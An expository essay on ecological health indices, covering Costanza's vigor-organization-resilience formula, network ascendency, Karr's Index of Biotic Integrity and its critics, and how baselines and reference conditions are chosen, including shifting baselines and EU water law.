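The total diversity of the flows, H = −Σ (Tij / T) × log₂ (Tij / T), is 1.722 bits. The difference H − AMI reflects the alternative routes carbon can take, and multiplying it by T gives the system's overhead. The table compares this web with three variants, listing the flows in the order algae to snails, algae to isopods, seagrass to snails, seagrass to isopods.

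| Web | Flows | T | AMI | H − AMI | Ascendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Some preference | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 100 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 28 |
| Strict specialists | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| Fertilized | 75, 25, 25, 75 | 200 | 0.19 | 1.62 | 38 |

The web of strict specialists is the most organized and the most fragile, since the snails would starve if the algae died. Ulanowicz concludes that a healthy ecosystem needs enough of both ascendency and overhead. Multiplying organization by resilience fits this idea, because with AMI as organization and H − AMI as resilience, the web without preferences and the web of strict specialists both score zero.

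The measures of organization and resilience are not independent. Costanza gives no rule for converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. If both were divided by H, they would always add up to 1, so their product could never exceed 0.25. Resilience measured this way is the part of H not counted as organization, which is a narrower idea than the ability to recover from stress.

### Six estuaries and a plankton bloom

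Costanza and Mageau tried the method on flow networks published by other researchers. They plotted ascendency against overhead and proposed that healthy systems would lie in a region where the two are in balance, but they did not calculate V × O × R.

Among six estuaries, the Swartkops and the Kromme in South Africa had the largest total flows. The Swartkops receives heavy pollution from farms and industry. The Kromme is relatively pristine, though its natural environment is very unpredictable. Costanza and Mageau judged the Kromme's position on the plot healthier, and said similar arguments could be made for the other four estuaries. They explained the positions after seeing them and had no separate measure of health to check them against, so the comparison illustrates the method more than it tests it.

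They also plotted a computer simulation of plankton off southern Africa after rising deep water brought up nitrogen. The burst of growth faded and overhead increased. As nitrogen ran short, competition made the system more efficient, and ascendency rose relative to overhead. By the eighteenth day the community had high ascendency, low overhead and low total flow, as expected in the nutrient-poor open ocean. This matches the theory of how ecosystems develop, but vigor and this measure of resilience were both low at the end, so the formula V × O × R could have given a falling score while the plankton recovered.

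Costanza and Mageau account for such differences by letting the healthy region vary by ecosystem. Estuaries are changeable, so their healthy region lies toward overhead, while the open ocean's lies toward ascendency.

### When pollution raises the score

Sewage and fertilizer make water more productive, which raises its vigor. Suppose nutrient pollution raises a bay's vigor from 1 to 2 and lowers its organization from 0.6 to 0.4, while resilience stays at 0.5. The health score, which is the product of the three, rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so the polluted bay appears healthier.

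Costanza answers that pollution "usually" lowers organization and resilience by more than it raises metabolism. Artificially enriched waters tend to have fewer species, shorter food chains and less resilience, whereas naturally rich waters have had time to develop diversity to match their productivity. In the example, the score would drop below its starting value if resilience also fell below 0.375. Pollution may often have this effect, but the formula does not guarantee it.

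Ulanowicz (1986) had defined the problem in almost the opposite way in *A Phenomenological Perspective of Ecological Development*. He argued that network measures could give "eutrophication", the effect of excess nutrients, a precise meaning. By his definition, throughput rises more than enough to offset a fall in AMI, so ascendency increases. In that case, V × O also increases, and only a loss of resilience can lower the score. But alternative routes can increase when organization declines. In the fertilized web above, H − AMI rises from 1.44 to 1.62, and the product of all three measures rises from 40 to 61.

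Patrício, Ulanowicz and colleagues tested Ulanowicz's definition in a field study of Portugal's Mondego estuary, *Ascendency as ecological indicator for environmental quality assessment at the ecosystem level*. They compared a seagrass meadow with two areas damaged by excess nutrients. The intermediate area had lost its seagrass and sometimes had mats of algae. The most damaged area had had no rooted plants for at least ten years and had regular, strong algal blooms. The last column of the table shows the product of the three network measures that Costanza and Mageau suggested for vigor, organization and resilience.

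| Area | Total flow (g/m² per year) | AMI | H − AMI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagrass meadow | 10,852 | 1.525 | 2.080 | 34,400 |
| Intermediate | 1,155 | 1.498 | 3.432 | 5,900 |
| Strongly polluted | 2,613 | 1.522 | 2.623 | 10,400 |

The meadow scores much higher, which supports Costanza's argument, but not for the reason he gave. Pollution did not raise vigor over the year, because the blooms were intense but short and production was very low the rest of the time. Patrício and colleagues concluded that Ulanowicz's definition did not fit this estuary. They add that total flow and ascendency rise strongly during a bloom, so a survey limited to those weeks could give the opposite result.

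In the other columns, AMI barely differs between the areas, and H − AMI is lowest in the meadow, so using it to measure resilience would rank the undamaged area as the least resilient. The worst area also scores higher than the intermediate one. Small differences may not mean much, because there are only three networks, built from samples taken in different years and largely from published diets.

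### When damage is resilient

Patrício and colleagues think the worst area may have scored above the intermediate one partly because its algal community is relatively stable. Once seagrass disappears, the sediment becomes coarser, and the plants have difficulty returning. Similarly, Rapport and Whitford describe the mesquite shrubland that replaced the desert grasslands as an "alternate stable state".

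A coral reef that algae have taken over could be just as persistent. If storms and fishing do not shift it from its algae-covered state, and it soon returns to that state after each disturbance, its MS/RT is high, and protecting its resilience would mean protecting the algae.

One defense is that resilience is only one of three factors. An algal reef probably has fewer specialized species and feeding links than the coral reef did, so it would score lower on organization. The defense works if the drop is large enough, which someone would have to measure.

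Another defense is to define resilience more narrowly. Rapport and Whitford call it the capacity to recover to the "original state", so persistence in a degraded state would not count. Costanza and Mageau make a similar defense by regarding a healthy system as one that lasts as long as a system of its kind should. They call nutrient pollution unhealthy because it ends the clear-water system "unnaturally" early. These definitions give the expected result for the reef, but only because they use the coral reef as a baseline, the system whose survival matters.

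### Healthy but new

Costanza wanted to avoid aiming for a return to some prior state, which he called "arbitrary and unrealistic" because people have shaped ecosystems for thousands of years. His example comes from the biologist Tim Flannery, who argued that the first Australians hunted many large plant-eating animals to extinction and, in many areas, turned dense woodland into open woodland that burned almost every year. The open woodland then lasted 10,000 years. Costanza saw no objective way to choose between the dense and the open woodland as the target for restoration.

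He concluded that healthy ecosystems "may be novel assemblages of species" if they do what people want and keep doing it. An engineer designing a wetland to treat sewage could therefore combine plants that had never grown together. Under Karr's approach, any alien plants among them would count as a loss of integrity.

Costanza accepted that this makes health depend partly on social goals, and regarded that as an advantage. He also listed remaining work, including tests of whether ecosystems with high vigor, organization and resilience last longer and provide more services to people. In 2012, twenty years after he proposed the formula, he still described both ideas as hypotheses.

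The formula does not require a list of native species, so it can give a novel ecosystem a high score. But to score organization from 0 to 1, someone must decide what counts as 1, and the richest food web for that type of ecosystem is an obvious choice. Costanza and Mageau's plot also uses nature as a reference. They describe healthy ecosystems as having "unimpeded natural development trajectories" and set the healthy region according to how much natural disturbance a place receives. They compare patterns of development instead of sets of species, which leaves more room for novelty than Karr's baseline does.

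### The Ecosystem Traits Index

More recent indices are more open about their baselines. Fulton and Sainsbury (2025), in *The ecosystem traits index is proposed as a composite index*, designed theirs to warn fishery managers when fishing is distorting a marine food web. It has three ingredients:

- **Hub species** are those whose loss would do the most damage to the food web. Fulton and Sainsbury rank each species by its number of feeding links, its number of predators and the importance of the flows through it. They take its best rank, and the top 5 percent are hubs.
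- **The Green Band** is the range of catches that a species can support, given its production. It comes from the relation between biomass and production in an unfished ecosystem.
- **Network resilience** depends on how dense the feeding links are and how much the flows vary. A resilient system gets 1.0, a partly resilient one 0.8 and a non-resilient one 0.5.

Each species receives a score for its remaining biomass and its position relative to the Green Band. The index averages these scores within classes of species, adds the averages, giving extra weight to classes such as hubs, and multiplies the sum by the resilience value. Fulton and Sainsbury call the resilience values "somewhat arbitrary" and adjusted them so that the final ratings matched how simulated ecosystems declined and recovered.

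They tested the index on computer models of four fisheries. In a model of southeast Australia, the index fell as fishing increased, but how soon it fell depended on the model's assumptions about feeding links. In one version, integrity stayed at medium or above until fishing reached the level that gives the largest sustainable catch across all species, but in the other it was already low at half that level. Fulton and Sainsbury had used simulations of this kind to set their biomass targets, so a good result here partly reflects how the targets were set.

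Calculated from historical data, the index stayed fairly high in the eastern Bering Sea but dropped suddenly off Kerala, India, in 2001, soon after fishing by motorized boats had increased. In projections testing the effects of climate change, scores declined in all four regions but rose when fishing was halved. The index could not distinguish fishing damage from warming damage when both changed the ecosystem in the same way.

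All four regions remained partly resilient throughout the historical and projected runs, so the resilience value was always 0.8. Every change in the index came from the species scores, so these runs provide little evidence of whether the resilience term is useful.

### Heat waves in twelve tanks

Ito, Waffender and Scotti (2026), in *Network indices show heat wave‐induced fragility in experimental food webs*, tested the network measures on living communities. They used data from twelve 1,500-liter tanks in Kiel, on the German coast, which researchers had stocked in 2015 with seagrass, seaweed, snails and small crustaceans. Four tanks had no heat wave, four had one at the end of summer, and four had three between late spring and late summer. The last heat wave peaked at 5.2°C above the control tanks, which was not hot enough to cause mass deaths. Ito and colleagues estimated the carbon flows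 in each tank.

Total flow, AMI and overall overhead did not change significantly. After the single heat wave, redundancy, the part of overhead that reflects alternative routes within the food web, increased (p = 0.034). Ascendency also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.089). Tanks with three heat waves generally changed less, perhaps because the first two waves had prepared the animals for the last.

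Ito and colleagues conclude that the indices reveal early signs of stress, but their evidence is thin. They compared twenty indices between the control tanks and each of the two heat-wave treatments, and only two of these forty comparisons passed the usual 5 percent threshold, about as many as chance would produce. The amount of dead organic matter that animals ate, a simpler measure, gave a clearer signal. It was higher after a single heat wave (p = 0.003) and after three (p = 0.021).

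The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret. Ulanowicz associates rising ascendency with undisturbed development, and redundancy with the ability to withstand disturbance. Someone who didn't know about the heat wave might see both increase and conclude that the tanks were getting healthier. Ito and colleagues could link the changes to stress because they had control tanks. They recommend the indices for judging whether European seas are in good environmental condition, but regulators have no control for a sea like the Baltic and would need another standard, such as earlier measurements or a less disturbed sea.

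## Whether one number can stand for the condition of an ecosystem

Glenn Suter, an American ecologist who later joined the EPA, thought such indices were a mistake. His paper *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993) is best known for arguing that ecosystems are not organisms and so cannot have health. But Suter also argued against combining measurements into a single score, and that argument would hold even if ecosystems could have health. *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor* (Soderlund 2013), an interview with Suter for an EPA blog, reports that the paper was among the top hundred in its journal's history.

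Suter argued that composite scores have nonsensical units and don't help to diagnose what is wrong. He also argued that nobody can predict their values, which makes them of little use for most regulation, and that a change in one component can hide an opposite change in another, a problem known as eclipsing. The fullest reply comes from 27 freshwater scientists, Vadas, Hughes and colleagues, in *Assemblage-based biomonitoring of freshwater ecosystem health via multimetric indices* (2022). They defend multimetric indices, which grade several metrics and combine the grades, but also list eleven concerns about how people build them.

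### Two streams that score 32

Karr's 1981 paper can be used for a simple test of eclipsing, though he did not present it as one. Station 6, the Indiana farm stream, and Station 240, on the DuPage River near Chicago, both scored 32 and were rated Poor. The table lists the catch at each station, with Karr's grade in parentheses.

| Metric | Station 6 | Station 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 (3) | 10 (1) |
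| Darter species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Sucker species | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Intolerant species | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Green sunfish | 0% (5) | 2% (5) |
| Hybrids | 0% (5) | no figure (5) |
| Fish caught | 63 (3) | 86 (3) |
| Omnivores | 57% (1) | 56% (1) |
| Insect-eating minnows | 43% (5) | 30% (3) |
| Top carnivores | 0% (1) | 1% (3) |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
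| **Score** | **32** | **32** |

The two stations differ by one grade on each of four metrics. Station 240 scores lower on insect-eating minnows and on number of species, because its ten species are few for a river of its size, while the other station's six are passable for a headwater. Station 240 makes up the four points with a darter species and its top carnivores. Top carnivores were one percent of its 86 fish, or a single fish, so one predator offset the shortage of species.

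If Station 6 had changed over ten years until its grades matched Station 240's, its score would have stayed at 32, and anyone who followed only the score would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Wertz Woods and Station 220, on the Fox River, both scored 44, but their grades differ on seven metrics. Station 220 had two intolerant species, and Wertz Woods had none. Wertz Woods had fewer omnivores, no green sunfish and far more insect-eating minnows (66 percent against 19). Someone who mainly wanted to protect sensitive fish would choose Station 220 despite the tied scores.

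Metrics can offset each other within one catch. Every fish caught at Station 6 was a minnow. Omnivores made up 57 percent of the catch, which earned the lowest grade on one metric, and insect-eaters made up the other 43 percent, which earned the highest grade on another.

Vadas and colleagues reply that a low grade on one metric may reduce the total slightly but will not overwhelm it. This is true, but it doesn't address Suter's complaint. Eclipsing is a real fault of these scores because a total that barely changes when one metric collapses hides the collapse.

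A very high or very low score is more informative about the individual metrics than a middling one. Twelve grades of 1, 3 or 5 can add up to 32 in 58,278 ways, but to 58 in only 12 ways and to 60 in only one. Jordan Creek's 58 therefore means that it earned full marks on eleven metrics and a middle grade on the other. Real streams show far fewer combinations because many of the metrics rise and fall together, but a middling score still leaves open what is wrong.

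### What adding and multiplying assume

Suter's complaint about "nonsense units" is easiest to see with raw measurements. Suppose pond A has 12 species and 2 kilograms of fish, and pond B has 8 species and 4 kilograms. Adding the numbers gives 14 for A and 12 for B. Weighing the same fish in grams changes the totals to 2,012 and 4,008, which puts B ahead only because the unit changed.

In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch counts an index as meaningful only if its ranking does not depend on the units of measurement. Adding raw values fails this test because a change of units can change the ranking. Multiplying them passes. A scores 24 and B scores 32, and switching from kilograms to grams multiplies both scores by a thousand, which leaves their order unchanged.

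Karr's index avoids the problem with units in a different way, by converting each measurement to a grade before adding. A stream gets the same grade whether a biologist measures in grams or pounds, provided the thresholds are converted too, so Suter's claim about units does not count against the index's ranking of streams. But a total of 32 is not an amount of anything, and the grades depend on further assumptions.

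Adding metrics together lets any metric compensate for any other at a fixed rate. In Karr's index, where every metric has the same weight, moving up one grade for darters adds the same number of points in a stream full of intolerant species as in one without any. Scoring by thresholds also means that a small change can affect the total more than a large one. Under the 1986 rules, a fall in omnivores from 46 to 44 percent of the catch adds two points, while a further fall to 21 percent adds none. Vadas and colleagues report that such steps make scores more variable, and that many later indices use a continuous scale, for example from 0 to 10. This removes the jumps, but someone still has to decide how much a change in darters should count relative to a change in tumors.

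In a product, a 10 percent loss in one factor always cancels out an 11 percent gain in another. Unlike a sum, a product doesn't let a high value make up for a zero. But passing Welsch's test does not show that this trade-off is right. If species matter more than weight, one could square the number of species before multiplying. Pond A would then score 288 and pond B 256, which reverses the ranking, and changing kilograms to grams would not restore the original order. Choosing between these two products requires a view about what matters in a pond.

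Costanza and Mageau (1999) recognized part of the difficulty when they wrote that one cannot find the state of an organism by adding up the states of its organs, because the organs' functions are "noncommensurable", meaning they have no common measure. A heart's pumping rate, for instance, is meaningless for skin or teeth. Costanza and Mageau's own formula multiplies instead of adding, but multiplication does not supply a common measure either.

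Taking the lowest grade as the score would prevent eclipsing, but it would also make the index nearly useless for ranking. Of the ten streams in Karr's table that had any fish, eight received the lowest grade on at least one metric. Those eight would all tie, although their scores range from 22 to 50.

Vadas and colleagues compare a multimetric index to a diversified portfolio. Combining metrics can steady a score, just as holding several assets protects an investor from swings in any one of them. However, an investor can add up shares and bonds because both are priced in the same currency, whereas counts of darter species and rates of tumors in fish have no common unit.

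### Whether a score helps with diagnosis or prediction

Vadas and colleagues dispute Suter's claim that indices have no diagnostic power by pointing to particular metrics. Tumors and eroded fins suggest toxic chemicals or disease. A shortage of migratory fish suggests a dam or other barrier. Invertebrates that shred fallen leaves reflect the condition of the vegetation along the bank. These examples show that the metrics can help with diagnosis, but only if a biologist looks at them separately. Suter was right about the single number, because the total adds nothing to the diagnosis.

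They also cite surveys that compared scores with possible causes at many sites. Across American streams, excess nitrogen and phosphorus were the main risk factors for poor scores, but for fish in the West the main one was a lack of vegetation along the banks. These findings are useful for deciding where to spend money. But researchers had to measure nutrients and vegetation as well as animals to get them, and no one can tell from a regional pattern which cause applies to a particular stream.

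Vadas and colleagues concede that scores are "somewhat unpredictable", because many pressures interact and differ between regions, but argue that the scores are still fit for use in regulation. Their best example is Ohio, which has used fish and invertebrate indices for more than thirty years to guide reductions in discharges.

Both sides have a point, because regulators do two jobs. Before granting a permit, an official needs to know what a new discharge would do, and a laboratory test of how much of a chemical kills fish helps more than an index. After the factory opens, the official needs to know whether the permit protected the river, and an index can help with that even if nobody could have predicted the score. Suter's claim holds for granting permits, but Ohio's experience counts against extending it to regulation in general.

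### Metrics chosen because they respond to people

Karr and Chu (1997), in *Biological Monitoring*, treat each candidate metric as a hypothesis. A researcher graphs the metric against a measure of human influence, such as the share of a watershed covered by pavement and other hard surfaces, and keeps it only if it changes consistently with that influence. The Ohio River team discarded metrics using a similar test. The practice is still standard. *Advancements in macroinvertebrate-based river bioassessment research in the Afrotropical region* (2025) defines a metric as an attribute that changes with human disturbance.

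Discarding metrics that do not respond to human influence is a sensible way to build a detector of that influence, but it limits what a low score can prove. An index built this way should fall as human influence rises, so a low score is evidence that a stream resembles streams people have altered. It cannot by itself show that the alteration did harm.

Karr and Chu report scores for Wyoming streams on an index with a maximum of 45. Nearly pristine streams in Grand Teton National Park averaged or approached 44, streams with light recreation scored 41, those with heavy recreation 28, and those in the town of Jackson 21. Karr and Chu describe the streams with heavy recreation as "clearly damaged". The scores are good evidence that heavy recreation changed what lives there, but calling that change damage requires a reason beyond the scores.

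Part of the problem is statistical, as on the Ohio River, and researchers can remedy it by testing every index on independent sites, which Vadas and colleagues recommend. They also warn of a narrower form of circular reasoning, in which researchers use non-native species to decide which sites are impaired and then choose metrics that count those species.

Testing an index at new sites can show whether it detects disturbance, but not why its scores should count as measures of an ecosystem's condition. In the American tropics, clearing the vegetation beside a stream generally increases the number of dragonflies and reduces the number of damselflies. An index that awarded points for damselflies and deducted them for dragonflies might detect clearing very well on streams its builders had never seen, but that would not explain why a stream with more dragonflies is worse.

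Some metrics need no baseline to justify them. Tumors, for example, are bad for fish whatever caused them. Most of the others measure an ecosystem's condition only if the natural community is the right baseline, and the index cannot test that assumption.

The same preference for detection can affect the weights. *A Multimetric Benthic Macroinvertebrate Index for the Assessment of Stream Biotic Integrity* (2012) describes a Korean index with eight metrics, one of which was weak at telling sites apart. Its builders limited that metric to grades of 1 and 3 to reduce its effect, so the maximum score is 38 instead of 40. This probably made the index a better detector, but the reduced weight doesn't measure how much the attribute matters to the stream.

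### What reviews found wrong with published indices

Reviews of published work have repeatedly found weaknesses in how researchers choose metrics and define reference conditions. In *A scientometric assessment of 30 years of the Index of Biotic Integrity*, Ruaro and Gubiani (2013) found 734 papers that had cited Karr's paper and examined 93 of them from two journals. They credited his ideas with helping conservation, but concluded that both choices still needed attention. In *Global trends and challenges in multimetric indices of biological condition*, Ruaro, Gubiani and colleagues (2020) found no common criteria for either choice, which makes it hard to compare results between programs. They considered separating natural variation from human impact the greatest challenge.

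Differences in flow and location make it hard for one number to represent a stream's condition. Vadas and colleagues describe French invertebrate indices that could not detect organic pollution in streams where the flow was interrupted 30 to 60 percent of the time. More than half of the world's river network is prone to such interruptions. Even a stream that flows all year may have unusual fish simply because it joins a large river nearby.

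Other faults come from skipping steps in building an index. Karr and Chu complain that many programs never check whether a metric responds to human influence before including it. Vadas and colleagues add that indices based on fewer than 40 sites per region are likely to be unreliable, and that neighboring sites on one stream are not independent evidence. They recommend rejecting any metric that varies more between repeat visits to a reference site than among the sites under test.

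Overlapping metrics are another common problem. If two metrics measure nearly the same thing, adding both counts it twice, even if no one meant to give it extra weight. Vadas and colleagues treat two metrics as redundant when their correlation is above 0.7. A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. A nursery stream full of young game fish may seem rich in top carnivores, although fish of that age eat mostly insects and other invertebrates.

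European countries have reported 297 methods of biological assessment, according to *Application of an Index Based on Aquatic Insect Biotic Integrity* (2026). Vadas and colleagues would prefer fewer indices, each covering a larger area, though they admit that local indices are often more accurate where they were developed.

The choice of index can change the result considerably. EPA sampled invertebrates at 1,392 randomly selected American stream sites and summarized the data in two ways. A multimetric index put 28 percent of stream length in good condition and 41 percent in poor condition. The alternative, which compared the kinds of animals found with the kinds expected, put 52 percent in good condition and 10 percent in poor. Vadas and colleagues take this as evidence that the multimetric index is more sensitive. It may be, or it may just have stricter limits, and the percentages don't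 show which. In some of the other comparisons they cite, the alternative was more sensitive.

### Using the score to decide where to look

Karr meant the index as a first screening and wrote that people should use the total "only as a summary" and consider the individual metrics alongside it. This answers much of Suter's objection about diagnosis, because a screening score does not need to identify a cause.

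Karr and Chu blame some of the hostility on older diversity indices, which they think gave the word "index" a bad name. They compare their own approach to multimetric indices of economic health. The comparison shows that such scores are familiar and easy to communicate, but economic indices raise the same questions about how to weight their components. *Composite Indicator(s)*, a page from the European Commission's research service, explains that weights may express each component's importance or may come from the data.

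The medical comparison is more helpful. Rapport, in *Evaluating ecosystem health*, wants indicators that reflect the whole system, give early warning and identify the cause, but finds that those that do one of these well often do another badly. Signs of trouble across a whole ecosystem suit a general check-up, but often appear only when the damage is well advanced. A sensitive species can give earlier warning. Lake trout in Lakes Superior and Huron, for example, should decline early when conditions worsen, but they return slowly because much of the ecosystem has to recover first.

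Rapport's medical examples also show the limits of adding results together. Doctors check for high blood pressure because it can precede strokes and kidney damage. They do not offset a high reading against good eyesight, and one alarming result is enough to justify more tests. The comparison with a check-up therefore supports measuring many attributes of an ecosystem, but not summing them.

Eclipsing matters most when a stream passes screening, because nobody then goes back to look for problems hidden by the total. Station 86 scored 50, a rating of Good, even though crews caught only 58 fish there, which earned the lowest grade for number of fish. A program that relied on the total would not have investigated further. Revisiting every stream that received the lowest grade on any measure would catch such cases, but that would include eight of the ten streams with fish in Karr's table. An agency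 with hundreds of sites, like the 243 that Karr classified in northeastern Illinois, can reasonably use the total to decide which to visit first, as long as someone also checks the individual grades of the streams that pass.

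## How the baseline is chosen

Suppose a crew finds 12 native fish species in a stream, and an agency scores the stream by dividing that count by the number of species the stream should have. The score depends as much on the expected number as on the crew's count.

| Baseline | Species expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish that naturalists recorded before farming began | 20 | 60% |
| Streams in a nearby forest that people have barely touched | 16 | 75% |
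| The best streams left in the same farming district | 12 | 100% |

The fish are the same in every row, but an agency that restores streams scoring below 70 percent would act only if it used the first baseline. Karr's index similarly compares each metric with a baseline, using thresholds for which values earn a 5.

Large assessments often mix baselines. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* (McNellie, Oliver and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. The assessment reported that ecosystems had declined by 47 percent since prehistory, that habitat integrity had fallen by 30 percent relative to a state without human impact, and that 680 vertebrate species had gone extinct since 1500. The Living Planet Index, which tracks vertebrate populations,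 starts in 1970. Each figure may be right, but because the baselines differ, readers can't tell whether habitats have fared better than vertebrate populations.

### Five meanings of reference condition

In 2006 John Stoddard, an ecologist at the EPA, and four colleagues complained that ecologists used "reference condition" to mean several different things, and they distinguished five meanings.

| Term | What it describes |
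|---|---|
| Biological integrity | A stream without human disturbance |
| Minimally disturbed condition | A stream without significant human disturbance |
| Historical condition | A stream at some chosen time in the past |
| Least disturbed condition | The best streams that remain in a region today |
| Best attainable condition | What the least disturbed streams would become under the best possible management |

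Polluted air and a changing climate reach even remote streams, so minimally disturbed streams are usually the closest available substitute for biological integrity. The least disturbed streams in a district may be in much worse condition, since farmers may have turned every stream there into a ditch.

The best attainable condition lies between minimally and least disturbed. If good management could raise the farming district's best streams from 12 species to 14, the stream in the example would score 86 percent. That score depends on a forecast, since nobody has yet managed the streams that way.

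Stoddard's group wanted to reserve the term "reference condition" for biological integrity. Others had used it more loosely. In a study of California's Central Valley, Slusark, Rehn and colleagues (2005) defined it as the condition of the waters least impaired by people. Even this lower standard is hard to apply there because people have altered so much of the valley's land and moved so much of its water.

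### How ecologists estimate a baseline

To set a historical baseline, ecologists use surviving evidence. Pollen and charcoal in sediment show what grew in a place and how often it burned, and old land surveys and tree stumps show where forests stood. This evidence is patchy. McNellie and colleagues note that researchers have followed few populations for more than a century, and that detailed records of a site rarely begin before people disturbed it. A sediment core may show that a valley was wooded, but it won't show how many darter species lived in its streams.

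The usual alternative is to sample sites with little human disturbance and assume that other sites once resembled them. National parks and nature reserves are popular choices, but they are unrepresentative because governments have tended to protect remote land and farmers to clear fertile land. The surviving sites may therefore never have resembled the sites they are compared with.

If there are too few good sites, researchers can estimate the baseline from damaged ones. Kilgour and Stanfield (2006), in *Hindcasting Reference Conditions in Streams*, did this for the Canadian streams that flow into Lake Ontario. They related the condition of each stream to the land cover around it, including the percentage of hard surfaces such as roads and roofs. They used this relationship to estimate what each stream would be like with less development, and treated the difference between that estimate and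 its current condition as the damage so far.

Suppose streams in a region have one species fewer for every 3 percent of the watershed that is paved. A stream with 12 species and 14 percent paving would have had 16 species at 2 percent paving. If no stream in the survey had less than 2 percent, the method shouldn't be used to estimate the number of species at lower levels, because Kilgour and Stanfield warn against predicting beyond the range of the data. The method also assumes that differences between streams today match the changes each stream went through over time.

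When records, sites and models all fail to provide a baseline, agencies ask experts. Experts can work quickly and with little data, but they may disagree, and often no evidence can settle the matter. For instance, ecologists agree that fires set by Indigenous people shaped vegetation but argue about how often those fires burned and how far they spread.

### The natural range of variation

The baselines described so far are single numbers, but an undisturbed stream does not have the same number of species every year. *Quantifying Ecological Integrity of Terrestrial Systems* (Carter, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines ecological integrity as the extent to which an ecosystem's composition, structure and function fall within their natural range of variation. That range is the values a metric would probably take without human disturbance. Floods, fires and volcanic eruptions repeatedly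 disturb ecosystems, and Lisle points out that every system is at some stage of recovery from a major event. So a forest that burned five years ago can be well within its natural range with hardly any trees.

Undisturbed places are now rare, so ecologists usually estimate the range from a period in history. In the United States and Canada they often choose the time before European settlement, which in the western United States means before the 19th or early 20th century. They describe the range as a probability distribution, which shows how common each value was.

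Someone then has to decide how unusual a value must be to count as outside the range. Suppose an undisturbed stream had between 11 and 19 species over a century, and between 13 and 18 in four years out of five. A count of 12 is inside the full range but outside the narrower one. A longer period will usually give a wider range, because it will include more severe droughts and fires.

Carter and colleagues worked on public land in the American West, where the government allows grazing, logging and drilling. They recommend a second comparison, with the conditions society wants. Wyoming, for example, limits surface disturbance to 5 percent in the most important habitat of the greater sage-grouse. People may also want something well outside the natural range, such as a river that no longer floods. Carter and colleagues keep the two comparisons separate, so a river can meet its flood-control target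 and still be recorded as having lost integrity.

### Historical and contemporary baselines

McNellie and colleagues divide historical baselines into four kinds, according to how much human influence they include. A Pre-Human baseline describes a place before people arrived. An Indigenous Cultural baseline includes hunting and burning by the first inhabitants but ends with colonization. Of the two Australian woodlands that Costanza could not choose between, the dense one fits the first baseline, and the open one, which people maintained with fire, fits the second.

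A Pre-Intensification baseline ends when human impact accelerates, for example through industry. It is the easiest baseline to date because fertilizer, heavy metals and radioactive fallout leave chemical traces. Colonization is harder to date. In Australia, for example, Dutch, Spanish and Macassan visitors had begun to arrive by 1606, the British colonized it from 1788, and settlement then spread unevenly across the continent.

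The fourth kind of baseline, called Hybrid-Historical, is a past state reconstructed from the least disturbed places that remain. Most of the stream indices described earlier use it.

McNellie and colleagues prefer a baseline that doesn't depend on history when the goal is to maximize native biodiversity in today's ecosystems. They argue that historical baselines are often impossible to measure, test or restore. Their alternative, called Best-on-Offer, compares a site with the richest existing sites of the same type, whatever happened to those sites in the past.

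The Australian state of New South Wales assesses vegetation under a 2016 law against a baseline drawn from survey plots. Researchers started with about 70,000 plots and kept about 36,000 that botanists had surveyed systematically since 1970, each covering 0.04 hectares. They sorted the native plants in each plot into six growth forms, such as trees, shrubs and grasses, and recorded how many species of each form were present and how much ground they covered. They then set the baseline for each type of vegetation near the upper end of these values.

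The calculation resembles Karr and his colleagues' method of drawing a line along the top of their species counts, but the two methods can select different places. In New South Wales, a lightly grazed woodland with many native plants could help set the benchmark, while an untouched but naturally poor woodland of the same type would fall short of it. The calculation is easy to repeat and update, but McNellie and colleagues acknowledge that the best remaining example of an ecosystem may itself be badly degraded.

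### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem the "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and does the same, so nobody notices the full decline, even if every measurement is correct.

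This can affect both attitudes and laws, according to an article in The Solutions Journal. Large plant-eating animals were once as common in the rest of the United States as they are in Alaska, but people who don't know this may not miss them and may object to bringing them back. Some fisheries laws require managers to rebuild a stock to its level of about 20 years earlier, even if fishing had already depleted it by then.

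An index based on the least disturbed sites can have the same fault, even if the people who run it know their history. Suppose an agency reselects the best streams in a region every 35 years and scores one other stream against them.

| Year | Species in the best streams | Species in the scored stream | Score against today's best | Score against the best of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
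| 1985 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 75% |
| 2020 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% |

The stream has lost a third of its species, and its official score has risen to 100 percent.

Keeping the 1950 standard would prevent this, but it would still leave out whatever the region had lost before 1950. The Ohio River index has the same limitation because its builders based it on modern catches. McNellie and colleagues suggest monitoring a permanent network of reference sites so that scientists can at least detect a falling standard, though the network would miss any losses from before it began.

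### Reference conditions in European water law

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), better known as the Water Framework Directive, sorts natural waters into five classes, from high to bad, by how far they depart from the baseline. A river has high status if people have altered it very little or not at all, and moderate status if its plants and animals "deviate moderately" from those of undisturbed waters of the same type. The law requires governments to aim for good status, one class below high. In Stoddard's terms, the baseline is minimally disturbed, and the target allows a slight departure from it.

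Governments first divide their waters into types. One of the two permitted systems uses three bands of altitude, four of catchment size and three kinds of geology, which allows 36 types of river in each ecological region. Governments then set reference conditions for each type, either by sampling a network of high-status sites or by modelling, which may include hindcasting from historical and fossil evidence. They may rely on expert judgement only if neither method is possible. If an attribute naturally varies too much for a reliable baseline, they may leave it out, but they must explain why in their river basin plan.

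The *REFCOND Guidance* (2003) takes officials through the steps, from sorting waters into types to drawing the boundaries between classes. Countries could still draw those boundaries in different places, so that water rated "good" in one would be "moderate" in another. The directive therefore requires them to compare their methods and adjust the results, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024) is part of that process.

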